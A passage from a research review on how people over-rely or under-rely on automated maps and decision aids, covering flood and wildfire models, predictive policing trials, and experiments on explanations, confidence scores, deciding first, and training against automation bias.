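Dusseau and colleagues compared seven flood models. The three that the federal flood insurance programme uses for pricing predicted an average yearly loss of $1.80 per $1,000 of cover, very close to the $1.74 that claims since 1978 imply. But the match depends on the period, because claims since 2000 imply $2.37. First Street's national estimates were about twice as high as those of the other models, and in Florida one company's estimates were about one-thirteenth of its competitors'. A model can also match total claims and still be wrong about a particular house, just as a damage map can give the right number of collapsed buildings but mark the wrong ones.

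Comparing models can't show which one is wrong about a house, or whether anybody relied on it. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found some evidence on reliance in 9.5 million home insurance policies. Premiums followed CoreLogic's wildfire and wind estimates much more closely than First Street's. Among homes with the same average of the two estimates, premiums tended to be higher when CoreLogic's was larger. Homes on which the models disagreed more did not cost more to insure.

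They conclude that insurers mostly use CoreLogic's figures and ignore the disagreement. This is reliance on one model in real financial decisions, but it may not be over-reliance, because insurers could have chosen that model after comparing it with their own claims records. No similar analysis covers planners, although First Street supplies data to more than 30 federal agencies and to state and local governments.

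### California's AI-mapped buildings

California also attaches rules to a model's output, but its fire hazard maps have three levels of hazard. In areas under local fire protection, new homes in a "high" zone must meet stricter building standards, and sellers must tell buyers about the danger. PBS SoCal's *New fire maps put nearly 4 million Californians in hazardous zones* adds that owners in a "very high" zone must clear brush within 100 feet and that new subdivisions there need several evacuation routes. According to HSJ Chronicle's *New fire maps increase hazard zones in L.A. and Southern California*, local governments must put hospitals and emergency command centres outside the heightened zones "when feasible". That wording leaves planners some discretion, so a study of over-reliance could examine these siting decisions.

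The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (CAL FIRE), which draws the zones, now gets much of its data on buildings and vegetation from Ecopia AI, a company whose software finds buildings, roads and vegetation in aerial images. A company employee says in Government Technology's *For Detailed Maps of Its Service Area, CAL FIRE Turns to AI* that it took about four weeks to cover the agency's 31 million acres, which contain about a million homes, businesses and institutions. According to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026), the agency uses the mapping to track features including buildings, evacuation routes and the cleared space around homes.

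Ecopia AI's own account, *Wildfire Readiness in the Age of AI*, says that the data contribute to the hazard zones. It reports 276,033 buildings in the fire zones of Orange County, compared with 221,846 in an open-source dataset, and treats the gap as a sign that the open data are incomplete. That is plausible, but without a ground survey, the extra 54,187 outlines could also include sheds or single buildings that the software split in two.

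Neither Ecopia AI nor Government Technology describes anyone checking a sample of the data on the ground. Government Technology does describe yearly "change detection", which lists new, removed and modified buildings. This keeps the map current, but a house under trees that the software misses every year would never appear as a change. Aerial images also can't show everything that matters for an evacuation. For example, a track that looks like a second way out of a subdivision may have a locked gate.

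CAL FIRE may well make checks that these accounts leave out, and neither account reports an error in a zone. The agency is in a good position to check, because its staff already inspect the cleared space on hundreds of thousands of parcels a year. If inspectors looked at 1,000 random buildings and found 20 missing from the map, CAL FIRE could estimate that the map omits about 2 per cent of buildings, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent. They would have to choose the buildings from a list other than the AI map, such as electricity connections, because a sample from the map would contain no missing buildings.

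### Patrols and predicted-crime maps

Police departments offer a closer view of how people decide whether to follow a map. Some use software that predicts from past crimes where new ones are likely and marks small squares for extra patrols. But officers also act on their supervisors' orders. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes an experiment in which the Pittsburgh police assigned officers to weekly predicted hot spots for a year. An officer's presence in a hot spot may have shown only that the officer was following orders.

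In Shreveport, Louisiana, local commands had more freedom. In a 2014 report for the research organisation RAND, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated the city's 2012 trial. Three police districts received maps that marked 400-foot squares orange if the model estimated at least a 40 per cent chance of a property crime there in the next month, and red if it estimated more than 60 per cent. Three other districts sent their special patrols to places with recent clusters of crime.

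All three districts with the new maps sent overtime patrols to the marked squares, as the trial required, but the monthly meetings meant to decide what officers should do there never took place. Police hours on the programme fell by more than 60 per cent from start to end. One command spent about 2,030 hours per district and the other 1,170. In the more active command, a lieutenant and crime analysts chose among the marked squares using recent crimes, reports of suspicious activity and a record of where patrols had just been. Treating the map as a shortlist and checking it against other information in this way is close to appropriate reliance.

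The trial found no statistically significant difference in crime overall, but with only six districts it could have missed a moderate one. In the more active command, property crime fell by 35 per cent relative to the control districts during the first four months, when officers put in the most hours. Because the extra effort and the predictions came at the same time, the evaluation can't show whether the map contributed to the fall.

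Officers in Philadelphia were openly sceptical. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) draws on 101 sets of notes from researchers who rode in patrol cars during a randomised trial in 2015 and 2016. For every eight-hour shift, the predictive policing software marked three 500-by-500-foot squares in each district. Some districts assigned a marked or unmarked car to the squares.

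Many officers thought that predicting crime was impossible or that they could choose better places themselves. One said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Others were angry about having to stay near the squares while colleagues answered urgent calls. One officer, with ten calls waiting, made clear that he did not intend to patrol the squares. He may have been right to put the calls first, whatever he thought of the software.

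Two officers complained that the software had marked nearly the same squares three nights in a row without a violent crime, and that it had missed a homicide by a block. These are weak reasons for rejecting the predictions. Even if a square had a 5 per cent chance of a violent crime each night, which would be extremely high, it would go three nights without one 86 per cent of the time. And because the software could mark only three squares per district, most crimes would happen outside them even if it had chosen the best three. A patrol car may also prevent a predicted crime, so a correct prediction can look like a false alarm.

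The officers accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same data but showed past crimes and left the conclusions to them. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite earlier research in which police were more sceptical of technology that directs patrols than of other technology. Some officers did find the squares useful. One who had worked in her district for years said they took her down streets she had never patrolled.

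Calling the officers' resistance under-reliance would require evidence that following the map was better than what they would otherwise have done. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, rates the Philadelphia programme "No Effects", although Ratcliffe and colleagues mention some positive results for marked cars and property crime. The researchers in the back seats may also have made officers more willing to follow the map than they would have been alone.

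### Planning software that went unused

Urban planners have a long history of not using models. In *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), Douglass Lee criticised the big computer models of American cities from the 1960s as too complicated, coarse, expensive and demanding of data to be of much use to planners. Planning-support systems, which combine maps with models of future land use, were easier to run but still not widely used. Vonk, Geertman and Schot surveyed people in the field in 2005 and found that many planners did not know what the systems could do, had no experience with them and had little intention of using them.

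Conservation planners have used models to choose areas for protection, often with little result. Knight and colleagues reported in 2008 that about two-thirds of the published assessments they studied had not led to action, mainly because the researchers had never planned for any.

This history is evidence against the idea that officials defer to whatever a computer produces. If they did, planners would have readily adopted planning-support systems, and the Philadelphia police would have been happier with their squares. But it is little evidence of how planners treat a tool once they have decided to use it. Planners who never used a land-use model were not checking its output, and a planner who avoids most programs may still accept every map from the one they use.

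The older obstacles may also matter less now. A planner who lacked the training to run a land-use model in 2005 can ask a chatbot for a map of suitable housing sites in one sentence. Producing a map this way takes much less effort, but checking whether it is right takes as much as before.

### Measuring acceptance of wrong maps at work

No published study appears to have measured how often practising planners accept wrong spatial output. Surveys that ask planners whether they use AI or check its output can't measure this, because people can't report errors they failed to notice.

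A suitable study could use closed cases from a planning department, such as old applications to build near a river where a later survey established the true flood level. Planners from other districts would decide each case again with the documents available at the time. Some would receive a model map that later proved right, some a map that proved wrong, and a comparison group no model map at all. For every case, the researchers would record:

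- whether the law left the planner any choice;
- which other documents the planner opened, and whether one of them revealed the error;
- how long the check took, and who would have borne the cost of a mistake;
- the final decision, and the planner's reason for it.

The study needs cases with a correct map to measure how often planners reject good output. Suppose 60 per cent of planners with a wrong map approve an unsafe site, compared with 35 per cent of those without one. With one case per planner, the study would need about 60 planners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Several cases per planner would reduce the number needed, but not in proportion, because a careless planner is likely to be careless more than once. Planners who know they are in a study may check more than usual, so the department should compare the time they spend with its records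 of ordinary applications.

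## Interface changes tested against over-reliance

No published study appears to have measured how often planners accept wrong maps at work, so the evidence that changing the interface would reduce over-reliance comes mainly from simulators. One common proposal is for software to explain its advice. An explanation may expose a mistake or make it sound convincing, so a fair test needs both right and wrong advice.

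### A short reason for each detour

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments of this kind for the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated town. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog, a program called RoboLeader suggested a detour. Participants either accepted the detour or kept the convoy on its planned route. They also had to answer questions from a commander and watch camera feeds for threats.

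Each participant completed three missions of about 30 minutes. RoboLeader made six suggestions per mission, four right and two wrong. The commander sent messages saying whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Participants therefore had enough information to identify the wrong suggestions, so accepting one counts as over-reliance.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route. Sixty people took part, 20 with each of these versions:

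- RoboLeader recommended the detour without giving a reason.
- RoboLeader added a reason, such as a potential bomb.
- RoboLeader added the reason and the number of hours since it had received the report.

The second experiment tested the same three versions with 60 other people, but the map also showed hazards on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons now listed every hazard and the weight given to each.

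| | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 | Both errors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards shown on the planned route only** | | | |
| No reason | 3.25 (54%) | 0.85 (7%) | 4.10 |
| Reason | 1.14 (19%) | 1.10 (9%) | 2.24 |
| Reason and age of report | 2.65 (44%) | 0.75 (6%) | 3.40 |
| **Hazards shown on both routes** | | | |
| No reason | 1.00 (17%) | 3.75 (31%) | 4.75 |
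| Reason | 0.90 (15%) | 3.80 (32%) | 4.70 |
| Reason and age of report | 1.50 (25%) | 3.10 (26%) | 4.60 |

The last column adds up the first two. It differs by up to 0.2 from the overall scores that Wright and colleagues report separately.

In the first experiment, giving people a short reason reduced wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, with no significant increase in wrong rejections. Six of the 20 people who got no reasons accepted every wrong suggestion. People took about 7.5 seconds per decision with or without reasons.

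Wright and colleagues think the reason made people more confident about overruling RoboLeader. It probably also helped them see what to check. A participant who reads that the detour is due to a potential bomb can recall whether the commander has reported that threat as cleared. Without a reason, the participant can't tell whether the suggestion is based on something they haven't seen.

Blind trust doesn't fully explain the 54 per cent acceptance rate when RoboLeader gave no reason. The researchers had told participants in the first experiment that the detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so accepting it must have seemed harmless even when it was unnecessary. Neither experiment had a group without RoboLeader, so neither shows how many people would have chosen the detour by themselves.

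Google Maps sometimes gives a similar short reason, such as that a route avoids a road closure. Drivers who can see that the road is open again then have grounds to ignore the detour, but those who know nothing about the closure can do little except believe the reason.

### Why an added detail undid the gain

When RoboLeader also gave the age of the report, wrong acceptances rose from 1.14 to 2.65 (p = 0.016), which removed most of the benefit of giving a reason. The researchers had explained what the age meant but not how to use it, and they suggest that participants found it ambiguous and deferred to RoboLeader. For example, a bomb reported six hours ago could still be there, or somebody could have dealt with it since.

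Wright and colleagues also suggest that too much information overwhelmed people. This seems less likely in the first experiment, because participants who saw the age of the report felt less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason. The extra detail also didn't confuse everyone, since six of the 12 people who got all 18 decisions right were in the group that saw the report's age. Perhaps only some people had a sensible way of using it.

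The experiments don't show that maps should leave out dates. A flood map labelled "image taken six hours ago" leaves readers to guess how much has changed. A label such as "image taken at 6 a.m.; the river has risen 40 centimetres since" gives them a reason to expect more water than the map shows. RoboLeader gave only the first kind of information, so the experiments didn't test whether the second kind would have worked better.

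In the first experiment, participants rated RoboLeader least usable in the version that worked best, which gave only the reason. They also trusted that version least, though not significantly less than the version without reasons. As with the realistic 3D maps, staff preferences would have been a poor guide to which version to buy.

Tests of understanding can be misleading too. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* describes labels, diagrams and simulations meant to make navigators more aware of what a ship's AI is doing. This aim is reasonable, but it differs from helping them reject wrong decisions. In the first RoboLeader experiment, giving a reason greatly reduced wrong acceptances but did not significantly improve participants' answers to questions about why they had chosen a route.

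### Fewer wrong acceptances, more wrong rejections

When the map showed hazards on both routes, giving people a reason for the suggestion made almost no difference. People who were given no reason accepted only one wrong suggestion on average, so there was little over-reliance to reduce. They could see that the detour had hazards too, which gave them grounds to refuse it.

But they also refused nearly a third of the right suggestions. Wright's dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), reports that more information about the surroundings led to more rejections, regardless of how much of its reasoning RoboLeader showed. Of the two groups given no reasons, the one with extra hazard symbols averaged 2.25 fewer wrong acceptances and 2.90 more wrong rejections per person, so measuring only over-reliance would have made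 the symbols look successful.

This comparison is weaker than the one between versions within an experiment, because participants were not randomly assigned to the first or second experiment. The second task was also harder, since participants had to weigh two sets of hazards. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a fuller map leads to better decisions.

Whether a remedy reduces errors overall depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a remedy lowers the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions by a and raises the rejection rate for right ones by b. If q is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the remedy reduces the total number of errors when

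a × q > b × (1 − q), which is the same as q > b / (a + b).

For the short reason in the first experiment, a was about 0.35 and b about 0.02, so the remedy is worthwhile if more than about 6 per cent of suggestions are wrong. For the extra hazard symbols, a was about 0.38 and b about 0.24, so the threshold is 39 per cent. RoboLeader was wrong 33 per cent of the time, so only the short reason was worthwhile.

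The thresholds are rough because people would probably behave differently with a system that was wrong less often, and the increase of 0.02 could be due to chance. The rule also treats both errors as equally serious. If a navigation program is wrong on 1 per cent of trips and a short reason has the same effects as in the first experiment, giving the reason is worthwhile only if following a wrong route is at least six times as bad as rejecting a right one. Following a wrong route into a flood is easily that much worse, but following one into a slightly longer queue is not.

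### Pilots who checked less

Explanations can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots, 11 of whom had at least 10,000 hours of flying experience, to find alternative airports for aircraft that could not land at their destinations. The pilots worked at a simulated ground station at NASA and had to divert six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios.

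A planning program recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. In two scenarios it gave no explanation. In another two it added the chance of landing at the first attempt, for example 55 per cent. In the remaining two it also gave the reasons for this figure, such as conditions on the way to the airport or on the runway. Pilots could always look up the weather reports and approach charts behind the recommendation.

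When the program gave no explanation, pilots looked at this underlying information for 62 to 65 per cent of the aircraft. When it showed the chance of success, with or without reasons, they did so for only 28 to 44 per cent, a statistically significant drop. The pilots' trust in the program, measured with a questionnaire, rose as it explained more.

When the chance of success was at least 80 per cent, the pilots asked about other airports for 38 per cent of the aircraft, compared with 74 per cent when the program gave no explanation. When the chance was 65 per cent or lower, they kept looking for a better airport about three-quarters of the time. Checking selectively in this way is a sensible use of limited time if the stated chances of success are right.

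The experiment can't show what happens when the percentages are wrong. The recommended airport was always the best one available by the program's own measure of risk, so pilots who skipped the check lost nothing. Suppose instead that 5 in every 100 recommendations were wrong and that looking at the weather and charts would reveal every error. Pilots would miss about two of the five errors if they checked 63 per cent of recommendations, and about three if they checked 37 per cent.

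Sadler and colleagues list greater agreement with the program among their main findings, but explanation had no significant effect on whether pilots accepted the recommended airport. Pilots accepted it for 73 to 95 per cent of aircraft, depending on the condition. The study had only 12 pilots, who mostly agreed with the program anyway, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

The pilots and the convoy supervisors responded differently perhaps because the independent evidence was easier for the supervisors to reach. The commander's messages appeared on the supervisors' screens, and the written reason showed them which message mattered. The pilots had to open menus to find the weather and charts, and a percentage already on the screen was an easy substitute. This would also explain why the written reasons had so little further effect on the pilots' behaviour. But the two studies differed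 in many other ways, including the participants' experience, so a direct test would have to vary only how easy the evidence is to reach.

### Explaining the rules a system follows

Software can also explain its general rules before people start work instead of giving a reason for each recommendation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tried this with 72 psychology students who steered a simulated ship past another one. An aid recommended turning left or right, and 28 of these 32 recommendations were correct. Under the navigation rules the students had learned, a ship that gives way should pass behind the other, which in this task meant turning right, but a left turn was sometimes better overall.

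In an earlier study with a similar task, the aid did not account for this rule. Students often rejected its advice to turn left, even when it was right. In the new version, the aid accounted for the rule along with safety and efficiency, and the researchers told students so. Acceptance of correct advice to turn left rose from 48 to 61 per cent. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85 to 68 per cent.

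This looks like an improvement in both directions, but the explanation may not have caused it. The researchers changed the aid's calculations as well as the instructions, and they compared two studies with different students. Each student saw only four wrong recommendations, so the second figure depends heavily on those four situations. The students still accepted wrong advice (68 per cent) almost as often as correct advice (72 per cent).

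Even so, explaining the rules could be useful for route planning. Drivers who know that a truck-routing program takes bridge heights into account have less reason to reject a detour that avoids a low bridge. If they know that it ignores temporary closures, they know to check for those themselves. Information about what a program ignores is more relevant to over-reliance, but the ship experiment did not test it.

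### Confidence scores

In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of 56 students a confidence score with each recommendation. The aid was wrong more often than in the first experiment, on 8 of its 32 turn recommendations. Students who saw the score accepted 61 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51 per cent for those who didn't. For correct recommendations, the figures were 76 and 75 per cent. Neither difference was significant, so the score did not measurably help students find the errors.

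The scores themselves may be partly responsible. A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 out of 100 outputs with a score of 80 per cent are right. The scores in this experiment went up and down with the aid's accuracy, but far too little:

| Displayed confidence | Recommendations | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 65–69% | 12 | 58% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 73% |
| 75–80% | 9 | 100% |

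A student who saw 68 per cent on one trial and 77 per cent on the next had little reason to treat them very differently, yet the aid made five errors in the first group and none in the last. A score that ranged from 58 to 100 per cent would have better tested whether confidence information helps.

Even a perfect score would tell students only when to be careful. Suppose that the aid is right with probability r and the student with probability h, and that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree about whether to turn left or right, one of them must be right. The aid is more likely to be the one if

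r × (1 − h) > (1 − r) × h, which simplifies to r > h.

The student should therefore follow whichever of the two is more accurate on that kind of problem. At 58 per cent, the aid is still the better guide for a student who would be right only 55 per cent of the time. A low score is a good reason to look for more evidence, but not to reject the advice when no more evidence is available.

Puzzlingly, the ships passed closer together, and so more dangerously, when students rejected the wrong recommendations (about 21 pixels apart) than when they followed them (about 57 pixels). The labels in the results may be reversed, or students who rejected wrong advice may often have made a poor turn of their own. Either way, it is hard to tell how much harm over-reliance did.

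In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) reached a similar conclusion about confidence with a different task, choosing the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission. Greater transparency made people's use of the system's advice more accurate, but information about the system's confidence did not. They also warn that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice in general.

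Many mapping products already provide confidence scores. Google's Open Buildings dataset gives one for each building outline, and the object-detection tool in Esri's ArcGIS Pro can save one with each object it finds. The Global Flood Monitoring service of the EU's Copernicus programme supplies an uncertainty layer and a mask marking places where its satellites can't reliably detect water. The experiments on ships and uninhabited vehicles are a reason to doubt that users will find more errors just because such information is available.

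The scores may be more useful for deciding what to check first. In the earlier example, a damage map flags 875 buildings, of which 400 are destroyed. Suppose 300 of the flags have high scores and 240 of these are correct. Crews who start there will find a destroyed building on four out of five visits, compared with fewer than one in two if they visit the flags in random order.

Scores on flagged buildings do not help crews find the 100 destroyed buildings that the map missed. To reduce omission errors, the map would also have to show buildings that scored just below the threshold. That would add to the crews' work, because most of those buildings would be intact. The map would also still miss collapsed buildings that scored far below the threshold.

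### Making checks cheaper

People are more likely to look for errors if looking takes little effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 participants. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In some versions, the AI only named an exit. In others, it also highlighted the path to that exit, and participants could check by eye whether the path was possible.

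The highlighted path helped most in difficult mazes, where solving the maze took much more effort than checking the path. In easy mazes, the path saved little effort because people could find the exit themselves. Explanations that were harder to use reduced over-reliance less. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers paid more.

These results fit the rule that checking is worthwhile when the expected benefit outweighs the effort. They also suggest that over-reliance is not simply a fixed habit, because people responded to the effort and the reward. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many earlier explanations may have failed because they did not make the AI's answer much easier to check.

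The same reasoning applies to a delivery route. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a road is closed, that a check would reveal 90 per cent of closures, and that driving to a closed road wastes an hour. The check saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 60 = 0.54 minutes on average, or about 32 seconds, so a four-minute phone call to the road authority would take longer than it saves. If the screen shows the authority's latest notice beside the route and the driver can read it in five seconds, checking is worthwhile on every trip.

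In the maze experiments, the maze on the screen was the ground truth, so all the evidence needed to find an error was in view. Many maps lack this advantage. If a road map is outdated, highlighting a route on it would only make a wrong answer look more convincing. To help users catch such an error, a display has to show information from a different source, such as a closure notice or a recent photograph.

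The earlier results on annotation and on choosing coffee machines also suggest that people accept more errors when checking or correcting them takes effort. The coffee-machine task was spatial, but its two displays also differed in ways other than the effort required.

Many of the NASA pilots asked for this kind of change. They wanted the weather to stay on the screen and the charts for the recommended airport to appear automatically. Sadler and colleagues did not test these changes. If the changes worked, pilots would compare the recommendation with its sources more often without having to trust the program less.

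A damage map could similarly show the images from before and after the disaster when an analyst clicks on a building. The analyst could then reject false alarms faster, but would still have to know where to click. The software can automatically check for errors that break a clear rule, as in the tests of GIS code described earlier.

An easy check can still mislead people. A driver who compares a correct route with a satellite photograph taken before a new road opened might conclude that the route is impossible.

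### Deciding before seeing the output

Another remedy is to delay the computer's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested what they call cognitive forcing, an idea borrowed from medical decision-making. The aim is to make people think about a problem before they accept a ready-made answer. They compared three designs:

- People made their own choice first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their mind.
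- People had to wait before the AI's answer appeared.
- People saw the AI's answer only if they clicked to ask for it.

The 199 participants chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, so the task did not involve maps. Overall, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so such a design may help least with the office staff who are most inclined to skip a check.

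Deciding first could plausibly help with routes because a driver who has already chosen the western road has a reason to ask why the computer recommends the eastern one. If the recommendation appears first, the driver may examine only the eastern road and find it acceptable. The airline pilots who drew their own routes examined a storm more closely, but this is only indirect evidence because the experiment did not ask pilots to draw a route before seeing the computer's.

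In the coffee-machine experiment, most participants made their own decision first when they used the flat map, and they also over-relied less with it. This may be another sign that deciding first helps, but participants chose this order themselves, probably because the flat map was easier to read. Telling people to decide first would not make a confusing display clearer.

Deciding before seeing the AI's output doesn't fully protect people either. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists sometimes gave up a correct first estimate for the AI's wrong one, although the two-week gap between estimates may have weakened the effect of deciding first. The experiment can't show whether deciding first helped, because it had no group that saw the AI's figure from the start. If it does help, the many experiments that use this order may underestimate how often people accept wrong output from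 ordinary tools.

People who form a poor opinion first may also stick to it when the system is right, as drivers in the Seattle traffic-report experiment may have done. Asking drivers to choose a road before they see directions would waste time on routine trips in an unfamiliar town and produce many bad first choices. The method makes more sense for people who have useful knowledge of their own, such as a planner who has visited the site.

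Deciding first is especially useful for damage maps because it can reveal omission errors. If an analyst marks damaged buildings before seeing the software's flags, comparing the two sets of marks will show which of those buildings the software missed. Ordinary GIS software lets the user do this by hiding the damage layer and switching it on afterwards.

Judging every building in a town would defeat the purpose of an automated map. At five seconds each, 10,000 buildings would take an analyst nearly 14 hours. A random sample of 300 would take 25 minutes and give a rough idea of how much visible damage the software misses.

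## Training, experience and review rules

The company that sells the software usually decides whether to change its interface, but an agency can decide who checks its maps, how to train those people and what has to happen before a map is released. Having experienced staff check the maps would be enough if they reliably found the errors.

### Whether professionals make fewer errors

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

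The main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to reveal a wrong recommendation. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of these trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 18 and 8 per cent after adjusting for age, sex and practice scores.

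The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, who could have scored 50 per cent by guessing. Only a person whose first answer is correct can switch to the wrong one, so the public had fewer chances to switch. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 35 per cent of the public's correct answers and 11 per cent of the cadets'.

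Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1 per cent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret. They would mean that the cadets avoided over-reliance without being any better at accepting good advice. But if the AI was right about half the time, both groups rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is difficult to believe. The number of trials suggests that the count of rejections includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those who had agreed with the AI from the start. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about over-reliance than about under-reliance. It also didn't test omission errors.

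The study also can't separate the effects of training and selection. West Point chooses its students, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. Testing cadets when they arrive and again after the relevant courses would be more informative, particularly if the academy randomly chose who took the courses first.

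Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that experiments with the public exaggerate automation bias. Of the studies they reviewed, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find the bias all tested specialists on tasks from their own work. Three studies of specialists doing realistic tasks did find it, but the evidence was much weaker. The review's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so these counts are approximate.

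The comparison doesn't show that expertise itself protects people, because specialists doing their own work also have more reason to care about the answer. Two studies in the review found automation bias when people with relevant knowledge did an unfamiliar task, such as medical students labeling articles by topic. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that tired image reviewers may look only at what the AI has highlighted, which could affect an experienced damage analyst as much as a new one.

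Other findings suggest that experience offers limited protection. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although inexperienced ones were more likely to follow them. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices.

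Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Long experience with a reliable model could therefore make senior staff less careful, so an agency shouldn't exempt them from checks.

### Warnings and practice with errors

The simplest training is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether it also helps to let people experience some of those mistakes. They had 23 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

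The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half the students saw it miss two of ten faults, and the researchers told them afterwards which ones they had overlooked. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

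At the first miss, 80 per cent of the students who had only received the warning made an omission error, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen misses in training. At the second miss, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. By then the warned students had experienced a miss themselves, which seems to have worked better than the warning. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference at the first miss is probably too large to be due to chance.

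The training had no effect on commission errors. About three-quarters of the students in each group carried out the wrong repair when the aid misdiagnosed the last fault. Most of them had skipped some of the readings they needed, but one in five had looked at every reading and still followed the wrong advice. More checking would not have helped those students, who needed practice in deciding what conflicting readings meant.

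Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory with the opposite pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing. People seem to learn which part of a tool fails, which is sensible if the other parts are more reliable. A damage analyst who has practised only with false flags may therefore keep overlooking collapsed buildings that the software didn't mark.

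Everyone in the 2008 experiment received the warning, so the experiment can't isolate the warning's effect. In a simulated flight task, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that a lesson about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It is easier to follow advice to check each recommendation than to look for something the software never mentioned.

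*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote two years after the spacecraft experiment, nevertheless states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the experiment if "prevent" means "eliminate", because nearly one in five of the students who had practised with misses still overlooked the next one. The review also says simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practising with a tool that works is different from practising with its errors, and could even make people check less.

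No one knows how long the benefit lasts. Bahner and colleagues ran the test on the same day as the training, so the first miss came within about two hours of the practice session. Emergency staff may go a year between a course and the next earthquake. Bahner and colleagues also don't report whether the training made students reject more correct diagnoses. A course for map users and a follow-up test months later should both include wrong and correct maps.

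No published trial appears to have taught GIS students or agency staff to check a chatbot's maps and then measured how many errors they found. The spacecraft results suggest that the kinds of errors used in practice would matter. Learning to spot misspelled town names probably wouldn't help anyone notice that a table join had removed every district without a shelter.

### Explaining what a map's symbols mean

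Someone who misreads a correct map needs an explanation of the map more than a warning about the software. In 2018, Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty tested this kind of explanation in two experiments with the hurricane forecast cone. Instructions that explained how to read the cone made participants less likely to agree with common misconceptions about it than instructions without the explanation.

The explanation's effect on how people used the map was less clear. Participants estimated the damage a hurricane would do at different places and times, and the explanation lowered their estimates overall in only one of the two experiments. Lower estimates aren't necessarily better, since a person could correctly learn that the cone doesn't show the storm's size and then underestimate the danger outside it. The averages also concealed differences in how individual participants responded. Tests of a training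 course should therefore include making decisions with the map as well as a quiz on what the symbols mean.

Experience with hurricanes doesn't seem to replace an explanation of the forecast. In one comparison, students from a hurricane-prone area and students from an area without hurricanes read forecasts in broadly similar ways, but those from the hurricane-prone area would evacuate a narrower strip of land. They may have avoided needless evacuations or become too used to the threat.

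Florida State University reports a survey of people in Florida and Georgia who saw either the traditional storm forecast cone or a newer version with inland warnings. The newer version helped people identify areas under a storm watch, but it didn't change how much risk they perceived or what they planned to do. One researcher said the belief that a wider cone means a bigger storm "can be hard to shake".

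### Accountability and second readers

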